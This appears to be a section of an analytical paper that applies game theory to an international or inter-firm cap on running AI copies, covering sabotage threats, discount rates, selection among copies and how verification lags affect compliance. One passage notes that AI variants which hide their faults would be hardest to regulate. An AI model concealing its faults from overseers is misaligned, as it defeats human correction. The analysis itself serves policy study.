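The game is therefore Chicken only if the lead is worth more than 2 to the actor that gains it and the other actor loses less than 8. If the gain were smaller, neither actor would be tempted to break the cap, and if the loss were larger, neither would yield. When both contest a prize of 24 and a lone breaker doubles its copies, these conditions hold if the exponent m of the contest function is between about 0.5 and 2.3.

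Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish subnuclear dominance from strategic monopoly, which helps to show where such leads might exist. With subnuclear dominance, a state could use AI to subdue adversaries in many disputes, for example with a cyberweapon able to wreck infrastructure, but the adversaries' nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on their existence. With a strategic monopoly, the state could do as it liked with its rivals. Rivals might find subnuclear dominance survivable enough to make the game chicken, but none would concede a strategic monopoly if they could still match it.

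An actor does not know in advance which kind of lead its rival is building, and this uncertainty is a reason not to yield. Suppose that in the example b, the harm from falling behind, is 6 if the lead is limited but 40 if it becomes a monopoly. The expected b reaches 8 once the chance of a monopoly passes about 6 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind a rival, and compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Somebody who believes the slogan would match any breach. A copy cap between great powers is therefore unlikely to remain a game of chicken for long unless both are confident that they could tolerate second place. Chicken is a better description of firms in a growing market, where the runner-up still makes a good profit.

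### Threats against data centres

Enforcing the cap may be a game of chicken even when the copying itself is not. A state that has kept the cap can threaten to disable its rival's data centres. The threatening state wins if the rival shuts down its extra copies, and the rival wins if the threatening state backs down. If neither gives way, they may end up at war. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how language models choose in such games, similarly treats races for AI capability as prisoner's dilemmas and brinkmanship as chicken.

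Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains states from bidding for dominance in AI. They describe a ladder of escalating attacks that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a system during training, much as the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to make the ladder clear to each other and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not endanger many people.

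The credibility of a threat to sabotage a breach depends on what else the threatening state could do. With H1 = 4, H2 = 14 and w = 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state can match a breach and lose 5, so it would attack only if it expected to lose less than 5 from the attack and any retaliation. In the chicken example, a state loses 12 by matching and 10 by yielding, so an attack that stopped the breach would be worthwhile if the state expected to lose less than 10 from it. Sabotage is therefore a more credible threat in chicken, where a state has no good way to respond in kind. If an attack would leave the breaker at −10 instead of 2, a chance of attack above one in six is enough to remove the temptation to breach.

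Copies are a worse target than a training run. A project to build a more powerful model occupies a few large sites and has a finishing date, so a rival knows roughly what to hit and by when. Extra copies can run in dozens of data centres alongside permitted ones, and attacking many data centres at once is near the top of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to open their facilities to inspection partly so that nobody attacks data centres that merely run consumer services, but the copies that breach a cap may be running exactly those services. The threat would be more credible against copies working on AI research. The danger Hendrycks and colleagues describe there begins when the owner of one AI researcher working at 100 times human speed copies it 10,000 times.

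A breach can also grow in small steps. Schelling calls this salami tactics and compares it to a child who, told not to go in the water, first dips his feet in, then stands up, then starts wading. A state that will not risk war over 100 extra copies may never think the next 100 are worth the risk either. An actor that expands this way gives up the advantage of an open commitment, because it must be able to call each step a mistake and reverse it.

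Getting a state to reverse a breach of the cap is harder than deterring the breach. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make it act. A deterrent threat can wait indefinitely, and the cap marks the line the rival must not cross. To compel a retreat, the threatening state has to make the first move and set a deadline. It also has to specify how far the rival must retreat, for instance to the cap or below it to offset what the extra copies produced. The rival also has to believe that complying will not lead to more demands.

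Schelling's example of gentler pressure comes from 1945, when French troops occupied a valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman withheld supplies from the French army until it withdrew, which worked because the French depended on them. A state that controls the chip supply could similarly withhold chips from a rival that exceeds a copy cap, leaving the rival to decide whether to escalate. But a rival that already has the chips it needs would be affected only slowly.

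Threats of sabotage also depend on each side being able to see and damage the other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes stability conditional on both abilities, and notes that rivals may escalate by carrying out attacks as well as by threatening them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may make projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. A state that wanted to stop its rival from running extra copies would then have to accept them or risk a war.

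## How heavily actors weigh the long-run cost of selection

Two pairs of rivals with the same gains and harms can be in different games if they give different weight to a harm that is years away and may never come. In the model, that weight is w. With the base values (g = 2, a = 4, b = 6, H1 = 10 and H2 = 12), an actor that breaks the cap alone gains 6 and loses 10w, so an actor that trusts its rival stops wanting to break the cap once w passes 0.6. If both break it, each gains 2 and loses 12w, so they prefer the cap to no cap only when w is above about 0.17. The fear test holds at any w. The game is therefore assurance when w is above 0.6, a prisoner's dilemma between 0.17 and 0.6, and deadlock below that.

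### What goes into the weight

An actor can doubt the case for a cap in three ways. Let h be the chance that selection among copies does harm at all, e the share of that harm that a cap would prevent, and d the discount for the time before the harm arrives. Then

w = h × e × d.

The formula includes the share e because the model measures every payoff against the outcome where both actors keep the cap. Harm that would occur even under the cap is part of every outcome, so it can't affect the choice.

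Because w is a product of fractions, it shrinks fairly quickly. An actor that is 80 per cent sure of the harm, expects a cap to prevent 80 per cent of it and discounts the result by 20 per cent for delay has a w of only 0.51. That actor accepts most of the argument for a cap but still faces a prisoner's dilemma in the base example.

The thresholds also depend on the size of the harm, because the tests use only wH1 and wH2. If H1 were 100 and H2 were 120, temptation would end at w = 0.06. An actor that put each part at only 0.4 would have a w of 0.064 and would keep the cap as long as its rival did. So people who think selection could destroy everything they value can doubt every part and still want a cap. But nobody knows how to measure H1, so a modest chance of that loss is unlikely to persuade a finance ministry.

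### How delay changes the game

Discounting means giving a loss less weight the later it comes. At a yearly rate i, a loss T years away has the weight

d = 1 / (1 + i)^T.

If an actor is certain of the harm and certain that a cap would prevent it, then w = d. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the game is then an assurance game only if the harm arrives within about 5 years, and it is deadlock if the harm is more than about 19 years away. At 5 per cent the limits are about 10 and 37 years, and at 2 per cent they are about 26 and 90. Any doubt about h or e shortens these limits.

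These dates assume that the actor gains from a breach at once, as one with idle chips would. If it must first spend three years building a data centre, a harm 8 years away would still deter it at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Deterrence depends on the time between gain and harm, so a cap is more fragile among actors that already own more hardware than the cap lets them use.

The dates also depend on the harm falling all at once, although damage from selection might be permanent. A permanent loss of 1 a year has a present value of 10 at a discount rate of 10 per cent, the same as H1 in the base example, but 50 at 2 per cent. An actor with the lower rate would then turn down a single gain of 6 even if the loss began a century later. However, if the lead from a breach were also permanent, the lower rate would raise its value in the same proportion, and the limit would return to 26 years. A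 patient actor's choice therefore depends on whether the lead would last as well as whether the harm would.

### Rates that firms and governments use

Firms rarely publish their discount rates, but managers sometimes mention them on calls with analysts. For *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) had a team read 74,000 paragraphs from such calls between 2002 and 2021. The lowest return that firms said they would accept from a new project averaged 15.7 per cent, while their own estimates of what it cost them to raise money averaged 8.4 per cent. Part of the gap arises because many firms leave some head-office costs out of a project's forecast and demand a higher return to compensate. A later summary, *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), puts the average gap at 3 percentage points. Adding that to the 8.4 per cent suggests an effective rate of about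 11.4 per cent.

Governments use lower discount rates. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public projects and regulations, sets a rate of 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, recommended starting at 3 per cent instead, or at 1.5 per cent for projects that insure society against severe disasters. Both rates would also fall in steps.

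Applied to the base example, these rates give the following limits.

| Rate | Assurance if harm comes within | Deadlock if harm comes after |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, stated (15.7%) | 4 years | 12 years |
| Firms, adjusted for overhead (11.4%) | 5 years | 17 years |
| Firms, cost of raising money (8.4%) | 6 years | 22 years |
| Green Book, current | 15 years | 56 years |
| Green Book, recommended | 17 years | 67 years |
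| Green Book, recommended for insurance | 36 years | more than 125 years |

The firms' rates include inflation, but the government's do not. Subtracting 2 per cent for inflation changes the limits in the second row to about 6 and 20 years, which doesn't close the gap.

If the harm is ten years away, two firms that apply their own discount rates are in a prisoner's dilemma, while a government that applies its rate to the same payoffs is in an assurance game. The government therefore has a reason to impose a cap that neither firm would keep voluntarily. It is doubtful that the government could treat the cap as insurance and so apply a lower rate. Freeman and Groom's examples of insurance are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, which bring the most benefit when society is doing worst. A cap that prevented a slide into poverty or worse would fit that description, but they would allow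 the lower rate only where the Treasury is persuaded, and there is far more evidence about epidemics than about selection among AI copies.

Firms are also unlikely to use a separate discount rate for a harm of this kind. According to Gormsen and Huber, most firms use one rate to value all projects, and most change it less than once in five years. Firms that face little competition have a wider gap between their stated rate and their cost of capital. A dominant AI company may therefore discount distant harm more heavily than a struggling one, even though it has less to fear from rivals. The data cover only listed companies and end in 2021, and investors in younger AI companies probably demand higher returns.

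### Leaders who will have left office

A government's official discount rate describes how civil servants should weigh a project, but the person who decides whether to break a cap may care mostly about what happens while they are in power. An American president in a second term will leave office within four years. The extra output and the lead from breaking a cap come during that time, as does the loss from falling behind, while the harm from selection comes under a successor.

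Suppose a leader discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, has a one-in-five chance of leaving office each year, and ignores everything that happens afterwards. Each year of delay before the harm then multiplies the weight the leader gives it by 0.8/1.03, or about 0.78. The game is assurance only if the harm comes within two years, and it is deadlock if the harm is more than about seven years away. Few leaders are that indifferent to what happens after they leave. If this one gives half weight to harm that comes after leaving office, the limit for assurance rises to about four and a half years and the limit for deadlock to about 37.

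Caring somewhat about the future therefore does much more to keep a leader out of deadlock than to make the leader trustworthy. Between those two dates, the leader prefers a mutual cap to no cap but would still break it if the rival kept it.

Chief executives have similar reasons to neglect long-run costs, although owning shares should make them care more. If investors expected harm in 15 years, the share price would fall today. But investors also discount future losses, and at 11.4 per cent a year, a loss 15 years away lowers today's price by only about a fifth of its full size.

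### Discounting people who are not yet born

Whether a government should discount the future at all depends on its reasons. The Green Book's discount rate is based on a formula by the economist Frank Ramsey, which combines two reasons. One is that people will probably be richer later, so a pound will matter less to them. The other is pure time preference, which gives wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later.

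Freeman and Groom's recommended values give 1.25 × 1.5 = 1.875 per cent a year for growth and 0.5 per cent for pure time preference. They subtract 0.5 per cent because rare disasters make saving more valuable, which leaves 1.875 per cent. They round this to 2 per cent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, then add 1 per cent for the risk of an ordinary project.

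Pure time preference is harder to defend when the people affected are not the ones deciding. A person can reasonably prefer their own pleasure sooner, but being born later doesn't seem to make anyone's suffering less important. At a rate of 0.5 per cent a year, an injury to 1,000 people a century from now counts as much as the same injury to about 607 people today. Freeman and Groom note that some approaches to welfare set the rate at zero and deal with fairness separately. They keep 0.5 per cent, partly because of expert opinion, but recommend that officials also report undiscounted costs and benefits for projects that affect later generations. An actor that discounted only at 0.5 per cent would stay in the assurance game if the harm was less than about 102 years away.

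The growth argument for discounting is sound for most public projects, but it assumes that incomes will rise, and the collapse in income per mind that Bostrom warned of would make that assumption false. If income per head fell by 1 per cent a year, the growth term would turn negative and the discount rate would be −0.75 per cent. A loss 50 years away would then count for nearly half as much again as the same loss today. Applying the standard rate to this danger in effect assumes that it won't happen, because that rate depends on continued growth.

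An actor who refuses to discount people can still have a low w, because the effect of a present decision also fades. A cap with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing for good each year has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. That lowers e for a harm 50 years away much as a 2 per cent discount rate would lower d.

### Whether selection does harm

The chance of harm, h, combines the chance that selection takes place with the chance that it favours something bad. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, makes a strong case that selection will take place. An advanced AI system that can copy itself and keep its descendants' design stable starts a lineage, which grows exponentially if copies appear faster than they disappear. Others with no interest in reproducing must still compete with that lineage for resources. Schwitzgebel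 suspects that a future without such competition would be unstable, since one fast-reproducing lineage would be enough to restart the competition.

He does not claim that the result would be hostile. He writes that evolution often rewards cooperation, and that competition between groups might favour loyalty and companionship. Somebody who thinks selection has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and a 50 per cent chance of being harmful if it does, has an h of 0.45. That rules out an assurance game in the base example, even before any discount.

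Bostrom considers whether art, play and humour might survive competition because they are costly signals, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. He doubts this for several reasons. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. An auditor could check a mind's qualities directly and with fewer resources, much as lenders today look at bank statements rather than watches. And some signals have no value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, where chiefs competed by publicly destroying wealth.

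The best argument for optimism is that selection favours agents that plan for the future, whatever they value. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good*. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself, so both will gather first and spend later. On this view, evolution has favoured narrower drives because animals do not reason back from distant goals and parents cannot hand down their values unchanged. Machines might be able to reason that way and keep their values intact across generations.

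A thought experiment about settling space takes the argument to its extreme. One civilisation cares only about spreading as fast as it can. Another wants good lives for its members, but postpones them and sends out equally fast probes with instructions to start creating those lives once there is no territory left to claim. The instructions add almost nothing to a probe's load. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. The patient civilisation would keep its share of territory and its values.

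Applied to copies, this means a firm with good aims could run as many copies as its rivals and pursue those aims later. An actor that is convinced by this argument has a low h, so it sees little to gain from a cap. It will also want to expand immediately, because its plan depends on holding a large share when the race ends.

The plan requires goals that survive the race, and Christiano concedes that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He thinks people will more likely than not handle this, but would not put the chance at 90 per cent. The agents that companies run now do not plan around stable goals, because developers keep adjusting them towards whatever customers will pay for. The advantage of patience may also grow too slowly. Suppose two investors earn 5 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends 2 points of it. The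 patient investor has almost seven times as much after a century, but only about one and a half times as much after 20 years. Selection among copies could finish much sooner than that.

Some people would welcome selection. They think the dominant human culture has become too uniform and faces too little competition to correct its mistakes, and they see falling birth rates as a sign of this. They expect that if digital minds could reproduce whenever it was profitable, competition would again weed out bad customs. They also object that strict control over the reproduction of such minds would resemble slavery.

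For an actor that sincerely holds this view, w is at most zero. At w = 0, the base example gives it 6 for breaking the cap alone, 2 if both sides break it, 0 if both keep it and −6 for keeping it alone. The game is deadlock, and the actor would be 2 worse off if both sides kept the cap than if both broke it. Inspections and assurances cannot help, because it would still want no cap even if it were sure that its rival would comply. It would need a side payment of at least 2 to accept the cap. If it counted selection as a benefit as large as the harm that others fear, it would even prefer keeping the cap alone (worth 4 to it) to both sides keeping it.

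An actor that is unsure whether selection is harmful or beneficial has to weigh the possible harm against the possible benefit. If it thinks the two would be equally large, it must be more than 80 per cent confident that selection is harmful for the game to become an assurance game, even with no delay and a perfectly effective cap. At about 58 per cent confidence or less, it would not want a cap at all.

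### Whether a cap stops selection

The case for a copy cap is weakest on e, the remaining part of w. Even a cap that gives each actor a fixed share allows selection among that actor's own copies. If this selection causes half of the harm, e cannot exceed 0.5 even if everyone complies, and the base example cannot be an assurance game.

The Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958, shows how this works in a population of fixed size. At each step one copy reproduces and its offspring replaces a copy chosen at random, so the total never changes. Let R be the fitness of a new variant relative to the rest, so that R = 1.1 means that operators copy it 10 per cent more often. The variant gains a place when it reproduces and an ordinary copy goes, and it loses a place in the opposite case. Both cases need one copy of each kind, so the odds of a gain against a loss are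 always R to 1, however many copies the variant has. The chance that a single copy's descendants eventually take over a population of N is

(1 − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R^N).

For N = 100 and R = 1.1, the variant's chance of taking over is about 0.09, compared with 0.01 for a variant with no advantage.

Most fitter variants therefore die out by chance while still rare, but developers keep producing new ones. After ten such variants, the chance that at least one has taken over is about 61 per cent, and after fifty it is above 99 per cent. The population stays at exactly 100 copies throughout, so an inspector counting copies would find no breach.

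A much lower cap weakens selection by leaving more to chance, so bad variants would spread by accident more often. In a population of 10, the fitter variant has about a 15 per cent chance of taking over, against 10 per cent for a neutral one. A variant that operators copy 10 per cent less often than the rest has a 6 per cent chance of taking over in a population of 10, but only about three in a million in a population of 100.

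Having fewer copies can also delay selection. If each copy is equally likely to give rise to a new variant, for instance by learning on the job, a tenth as many copies will produce a tenth as many variants. Suppose this moves a single harm from year 5 to year 50. An actor with a 5 per cent discount rate gives the harm a weight of 0.78 without the cap and 0.09 with it. The difference, w, is about 0.7, which makes the game an assurance game. At 2 per cent, w is only 0.53 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An actor that does not discount gains nothing from the delay unless somebody uses the 45 years to find a remedy. The most patient actors may therefore value a cap least when it only delays harm.

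Other limits, such as one on how often operators may replace copies, would act on selection more directly. In the example, a successful variant needs about 56 rounds of 100 replacements each, on average, to take over. That takes about eight weeks if operators replace the whole population daily, and about 56 years if they do so once a year. But a strict limit would also keep faulty versions running for longer, because operators couldn't replace them as quickly.

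Another possibility is to limit variation. Bostrom points out that operators could make copying errors negligible by checking each copy against the original before running it. New variants would still arise as minds learned, gained abilities or exchanged modules, and he thinks that preventing all of them might require a society that never changes. But limiting developers to five new variants instead of fifty would cut the chance of a takeover in the example from over 99 per cent to about 38 per cent.

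A regulator could also change which variants spread. If a tax made operators copy the fitter variant 10 per cent less often, its relative fitness would fall from 1.1 to 0.99, and its chance of taking over would fall from about 9 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Bostrom prefers this approach to trying to prevent unwanted variants from arising. But the regulator has to recognise the harmful variant while it is still rare, and a variant that spreads because it hides its faults will be the hardest to tax.

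To enforce any of these rules, inspectors would have to count machines and also know which version runs on each one, how it differs from the last version and how often the operator changes versions. A developer would probably tell a rival how many chips it has long before it shared those details.

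## Hidden breaches, detection and repeated play

An actor can exceed a copy cap inside an existing data centre, and its rival may take months to find out. The payoffs so far give the value of each outcome, but not how long an actor takes to learn which outcome it is in. How much this delay matters depends on the game.

### What observation achieves

In an assurance game, an actor will keep the cap if it can see that its rival does. In the base example at w = 1, an actor must be 60 per cent sure that its rival will comply before it does so itself, and reliable inspection would raise its confidence well above that. No threat is then needed, because a lone breach would lower the actor's own payoff by 4. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to detect, since it would need huge new data centres that satellites and other intelligence could spot. Extra copies are harder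 to detect because a firm can start them on machines it already uses for permitted work.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence is not enough, because at w = 0.5 an actor still gains 1 by breaking a cap that its rival keeps. Inspection helps only if the rival responds to a breach by breaking the cap too, which turns the breaker's gain of 1 into a loss of 4. A treaty with inspections would fail if nobody were able or willing to respond to a breach.

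In chicken, visibility can help whoever expands first, because an irreversible expansion puts pressure on the rival to yield only if the rival can see it. But if the game repeats, the injured side can insist on swapping roles, so that the breaker returns to the cap while its rival expands. In the example with H1 = 4 and H2 = 14, the breaker gains 2 a round until the swap and loses 10 a round after it. Neither side would gain by departing from the new roles, so this threat is more believable than a threat to match the breach.

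### A repeated game with a delay

Suppose that two actors play the w = 0.5 game in every period, and that each keeps the cap until it learns of a breach and then breaks it for good, a strategy known as a grim trigger. The payoffs are now per period: 0 while both keep the cap, 1 for a lone breaker and −4 when both break it. This simplifies the timing of harm from selection, which arrives here in equal instalments from the start. The harm actually builds up slowly, and w already includes a discount for its delay.

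Let δ be the value of the next period relative to this one, and let k be the detection lag, the number of periods before the rival learns of a breach and responds. A breaker gets 1 in each of the first k periods and −4 in every later one. The total is

(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) − 4δ^k/(1 − δ) = (1 − 5δ^k)/(1 − δ).

Keeping the cap is worth 0, so it is stable if

δ^k ≥ 0.2.

At δ = 0.9, this allows a lag of up to 15 periods. In general, δ^k must be at least T/(T + P), where T is what a lone breaker gains each period and P is what each actor loses when both break the cap. If T rose from 1 to 4, the longest tolerable lag would fall from 15 periods to 6.

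Instead of inspecting on a fixed schedule, the rival can have the same chance of discovering the breach in every period. At δ = 0.9, a chance of about 2.8 per cent is enough, which means an average wait of 36 periods. This is far longer than the fixed lag of 15 because the breaker always runs some risk of early discovery.

Impatience is a minor obstacle. If a period is a month, δ = 0.9 describes an actor that gives a payoff a year away only 28 per cent of its full weight. At the 11.4 per cent annual discount rate that firms seem to use, the condition would hold for a lag of almost 15 years, and few breaches would stay hidden that long. The greater obstacle is that the response may come too late to hurt the breaker.

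### Leads that outlast the response

Extra copies might design a better chip, train a stronger model or win customers who never come back. Let d be the probability that a breaker gains an irreversible lead before its rival detects the breach. If it does, the rival's response has no effect and the breaker goes on receiving 1 a period. If it does not, both break the cap and it receives −4. Keeping the cap is then stable if

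δ^k(1 − d) ≥ 0.2.

A permanent lead may well be worth more than the 1 a period the breaker earned while hiding. In the last column below, its assumed value is 10 a period. Both columns use δ = 0.9.

| Detection lag | Highest d if the lead is worth 1 a period | Highest d if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 5 periods | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 10 periods | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The table treats d and k as separate, but a longer lag gives the breaker more chances to secure a lead. If the breaker has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in each hidden period, and the lead is worth 1 a period, the longest tolerable lag falls from 15 periods to 10. For a decisive prize, the last column is more relevant, and its figures fall quite fast as the prize grows. If a few months of hidden AI research could settle a rivalry, we should expect a repeated cap to fail even between patient actors.

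### Firms that can respond at once

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh first model a race in which each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at speed v, while a firm developing as fast as it can moves at speed 1. A single rate λ summarizes the risk of disaster from racing. Two thresholds separate low, intermediate and high risk.

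If λ is below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If λ is between that threshold and (1 − v)α, racing is an equilibrium, and so is "pacing", in which both firms advance only as fast as safety does. If λ is above (1 − v)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

At the lower threshold, two firms do equally well racing together or pacing together. Below it, both prefer racing together, so they are in deadlock. With immediate observation, there is therefore no prisoner's dilemma in which the firms want restraint but can't sustain it. A version of the model with more general profits gives the same result as long as the risk stays below a ceiling. In that version, the firms can sustain pacing, by threatening to race forever after any departure, if and only if they prefer it to racing. The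 same is true in the repeated copy game, because with no lag δ^k equals 1 and the condition always holds.

Between the thresholds, the firms can still end up in the bad equilibrium, where both race. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races. It therefore races, although both firms would do better if both paced.

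A lower discount rate favours pacing because the danger grows as the race goes on, and a patient firm gives later dangers more weight. If the risk above the safe level is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the thresholds. Faster safety research also favours pacing. But a leader already far above the safe level does better by racing than by waiting for safety research to catch up, so an agreement that works early may fail if the firms delay it.

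Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm deploys its model after a fixed lag and that its capability stays hidden until then. Profits and risk also begin only at deployment. A cheating firm can therefore build a lead in secret, and its rival learns of it too late to erase it. Below the lower threshold, pacing fails at every lag, and above the upper one it survives any lag. Between the two, it survives only up to a maximum lag. The table shows the results for a constant risk, using the values above and a discount rate of 3. In one unit of time, a racing firm can multiply its profit about sevenfold if its rival stands still.

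| Risk λ | If firms see each other at once | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Any |

At λ = 0.9, a firm that hid its work for 0.61 units would gain a lead that raised its profit by 84 per cent, but the danger of the race that would follow is just enough to deter it. At λ = 0.6 the same race is less of a deterrent, so firms are deterred only if they can hide their work for almost no time. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

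Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators who track internal research. This strengthens the case for the first of Amodei's three steps, because rivals are least likely to notice copies that do internal research. If a cap relied on public products to reveal those copies, the lag would be as long as the whole development cycle.

### Hardware growth and the time left to respond

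The time available to respond to a breach can shrink even if inspectors get no slower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. One may advance in secret, and the other must discover this and restart its own development before the cheat catches up.

In Gan's example, a country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and an undetected breach at 3.2. If the rival detects a breach in time, the race follows. Cheating therefore risks a loss of 1.5 for a gain of 0.7, and a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to remove the incentive. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so countries that fear a rival will miscalculate would want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

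Even 32 per cent may be hard to reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a violator will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would discover 90 per cent of undeclared data centres, 80 per cent of diverted chips and 20 per cent of forbidden work on declared machines. A firm that wants extra copies will run them on declared machines, where its chance of being caught is 20 per cent.

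At the start of Gan's pause, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up. Computing power doubles every six months, so that country would need only 8.6 months after a year of full compliance and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors then have to work harder to catch a breach in time, and Gan assumes that neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, cooperation can last about 19 months. It could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement would fail from the start if monitoring cost twice as much.

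The dates rest on invented payoffs and on the assumption that a country loses something vital as soon as its rival catches up. In Gan's own simulation, a cheater that overtakes a paused leader still finishes second once the leader resumes, so the breach is not decisive if only the final order matters.

A cap on copies has the same weakness if it leaves hardware free to grow. Suppose two firms have chips for 20,000 copies each and agree to run 10,000 each. In the contest example with m = 1 and a prize of 12, a firm that doubles its copies gains too little to be tempted, so the game is an assurance game. Breaking the cap becomes tempting once a firm can run three times its limit, which takes about three and a half months if chip stocks double every six months. Even if both firms complied, the cap would become harder to keep each week. Limits on idle chips, or a ceiling that rises with the hardware,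 would slow this down.

### When better information makes matters worse

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that faster monitoring does not always help. Two firms advance a dangerous technology until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In one example, if the delay averages more than 15 units of time, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. With shorter delays, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium. Each firm would still rather stop second, because it can keep advancing until it learns that its rival has stopped.

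The exception appears when a firm also fears that its rival may be reckless and never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. With an average delay of three units, rational firms can agree to stop on the same day, because waiting to see whether the rival has really stopped would mean racing on for a long time at great risk. With a delay of one unit, the wait is short enough to be tempting, so each firm waits for proof, neither stops, and the race ends in disaster in every equilibrium. With a delay of half a unit, the rival would learn of a stop so quickly that a firm gains by stopping first, and the race need not end in disaster.

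This could happen on the day a copy cap takes effect. Each firm might keep its extra copies running until it sees that its rival's machines have stopped. But a firm that shuts down copies can restart them, so it loses less by going first than it would in the model. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stopping were reversible, their results could change in either direction, because the threat to resume could support an earlier stop or a longer race. The firms could also cut their numbers in small steps, so that neither would gain much by waiting at each step.

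*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that each choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The danger rises as the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Each team chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what it sees the others do. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit of observation in a repeated game.

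That result is about knowing how strong a rival is, whereas a cap requires knowing whether the rival complies. In practice, it is hard to reveal compliance without also revealing strength. An inspector who confirms that a firm runs only 10,000 copies will probably also see that it has chips for 80,000. The rival then learns both that the firm has kept its word and that the firm could overwhelm it within a day. Inspectors could report only whether a firm is under the limit, but its rival would then have to guess its spare capacity.

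### False alarms

In a 1984 paper, Edward Green and Robert Porter studied cartels whose members could see the market price but not each other's sales. A low price might mean that somebody had cheated or that demand was weak. If the members ignored low prices, cheating would be profitable, so they had to start a price war whenever the price fell far enough. Price wars therefore broke out from time to time although nobody had cheated.

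Inspectors of AI would face similar doubts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ambiguous findings among the main challenges for verification. A jump in a data centre's power use could come from forbidden copies or from a new customer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in verification, describe a "missing chips problem". A government could hide chips and claim to have lost them, and a government that really had lost some would look the same. They suggest that chips might need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, so that an honest government could show that nobody was using the lost ones.

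Ending the cap permanently is a poor response to such evidence. In the repeated game with δ = 0.9 and a lag of one period, suppose inspectors raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods. If the first alarm ends the cap for good, each actor's expected loss over the whole game is about 12, compared with 40 if there were never a cap. If both sides instead suspend the cap for two periods after an alarm and then return to it, the expected loss is about 3.

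The suspension has to be long enough to cancel what a breaker gained before detection. With a detection lag of one period, a suspension of one period is enough. A lag of five periods needs a suspension of two, a lag of ten needs six, and a lag of 15 needs 32. Slow detection makes false alarms more harmful, because each one triggers a longer suspension. Any harm from selection during a suspension would also remain afterwards.

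In an assurance game, a false alarm does harm by lowering an actor's confidence in its rival, not by triggering punishment. Suppose that an actor is 70 per cent sure that its rival is keeping the cap, which is enough for it to comply too if there are no inspectors. Inspectors raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if the rival is breaking the cap and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. After an alarm, the actor's confidence falls to 37 per cent and it breaks the cap. This is a reasonable response to the alarm, but in more than a third of such cases the rival was complying.

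### Inspections that reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency that would assure a rival of compliance can also threaten the security of the state that provides it. A state that shows inspectors where its weapons are may help an enemy target them. Under a copy cap, an inspector who checks what each instance is doing might see a firm's unreleased models, its customers' data or a government's military work. Even the locations of the data centres would help a rival considering sabotage.

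Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves this security cost out. The repeated game can include it. Suppose that inspection costs each actor s a period for as long as the cap lasts, whether or not it is cheating. Keeping the cap is then worth −s a period, and the condition for a stable cap becomes

δ^k ≥ 1/(5 − s).

| Cost of inspection per period | Longest tolerable lag at δ = 0.9 |
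|---|---|
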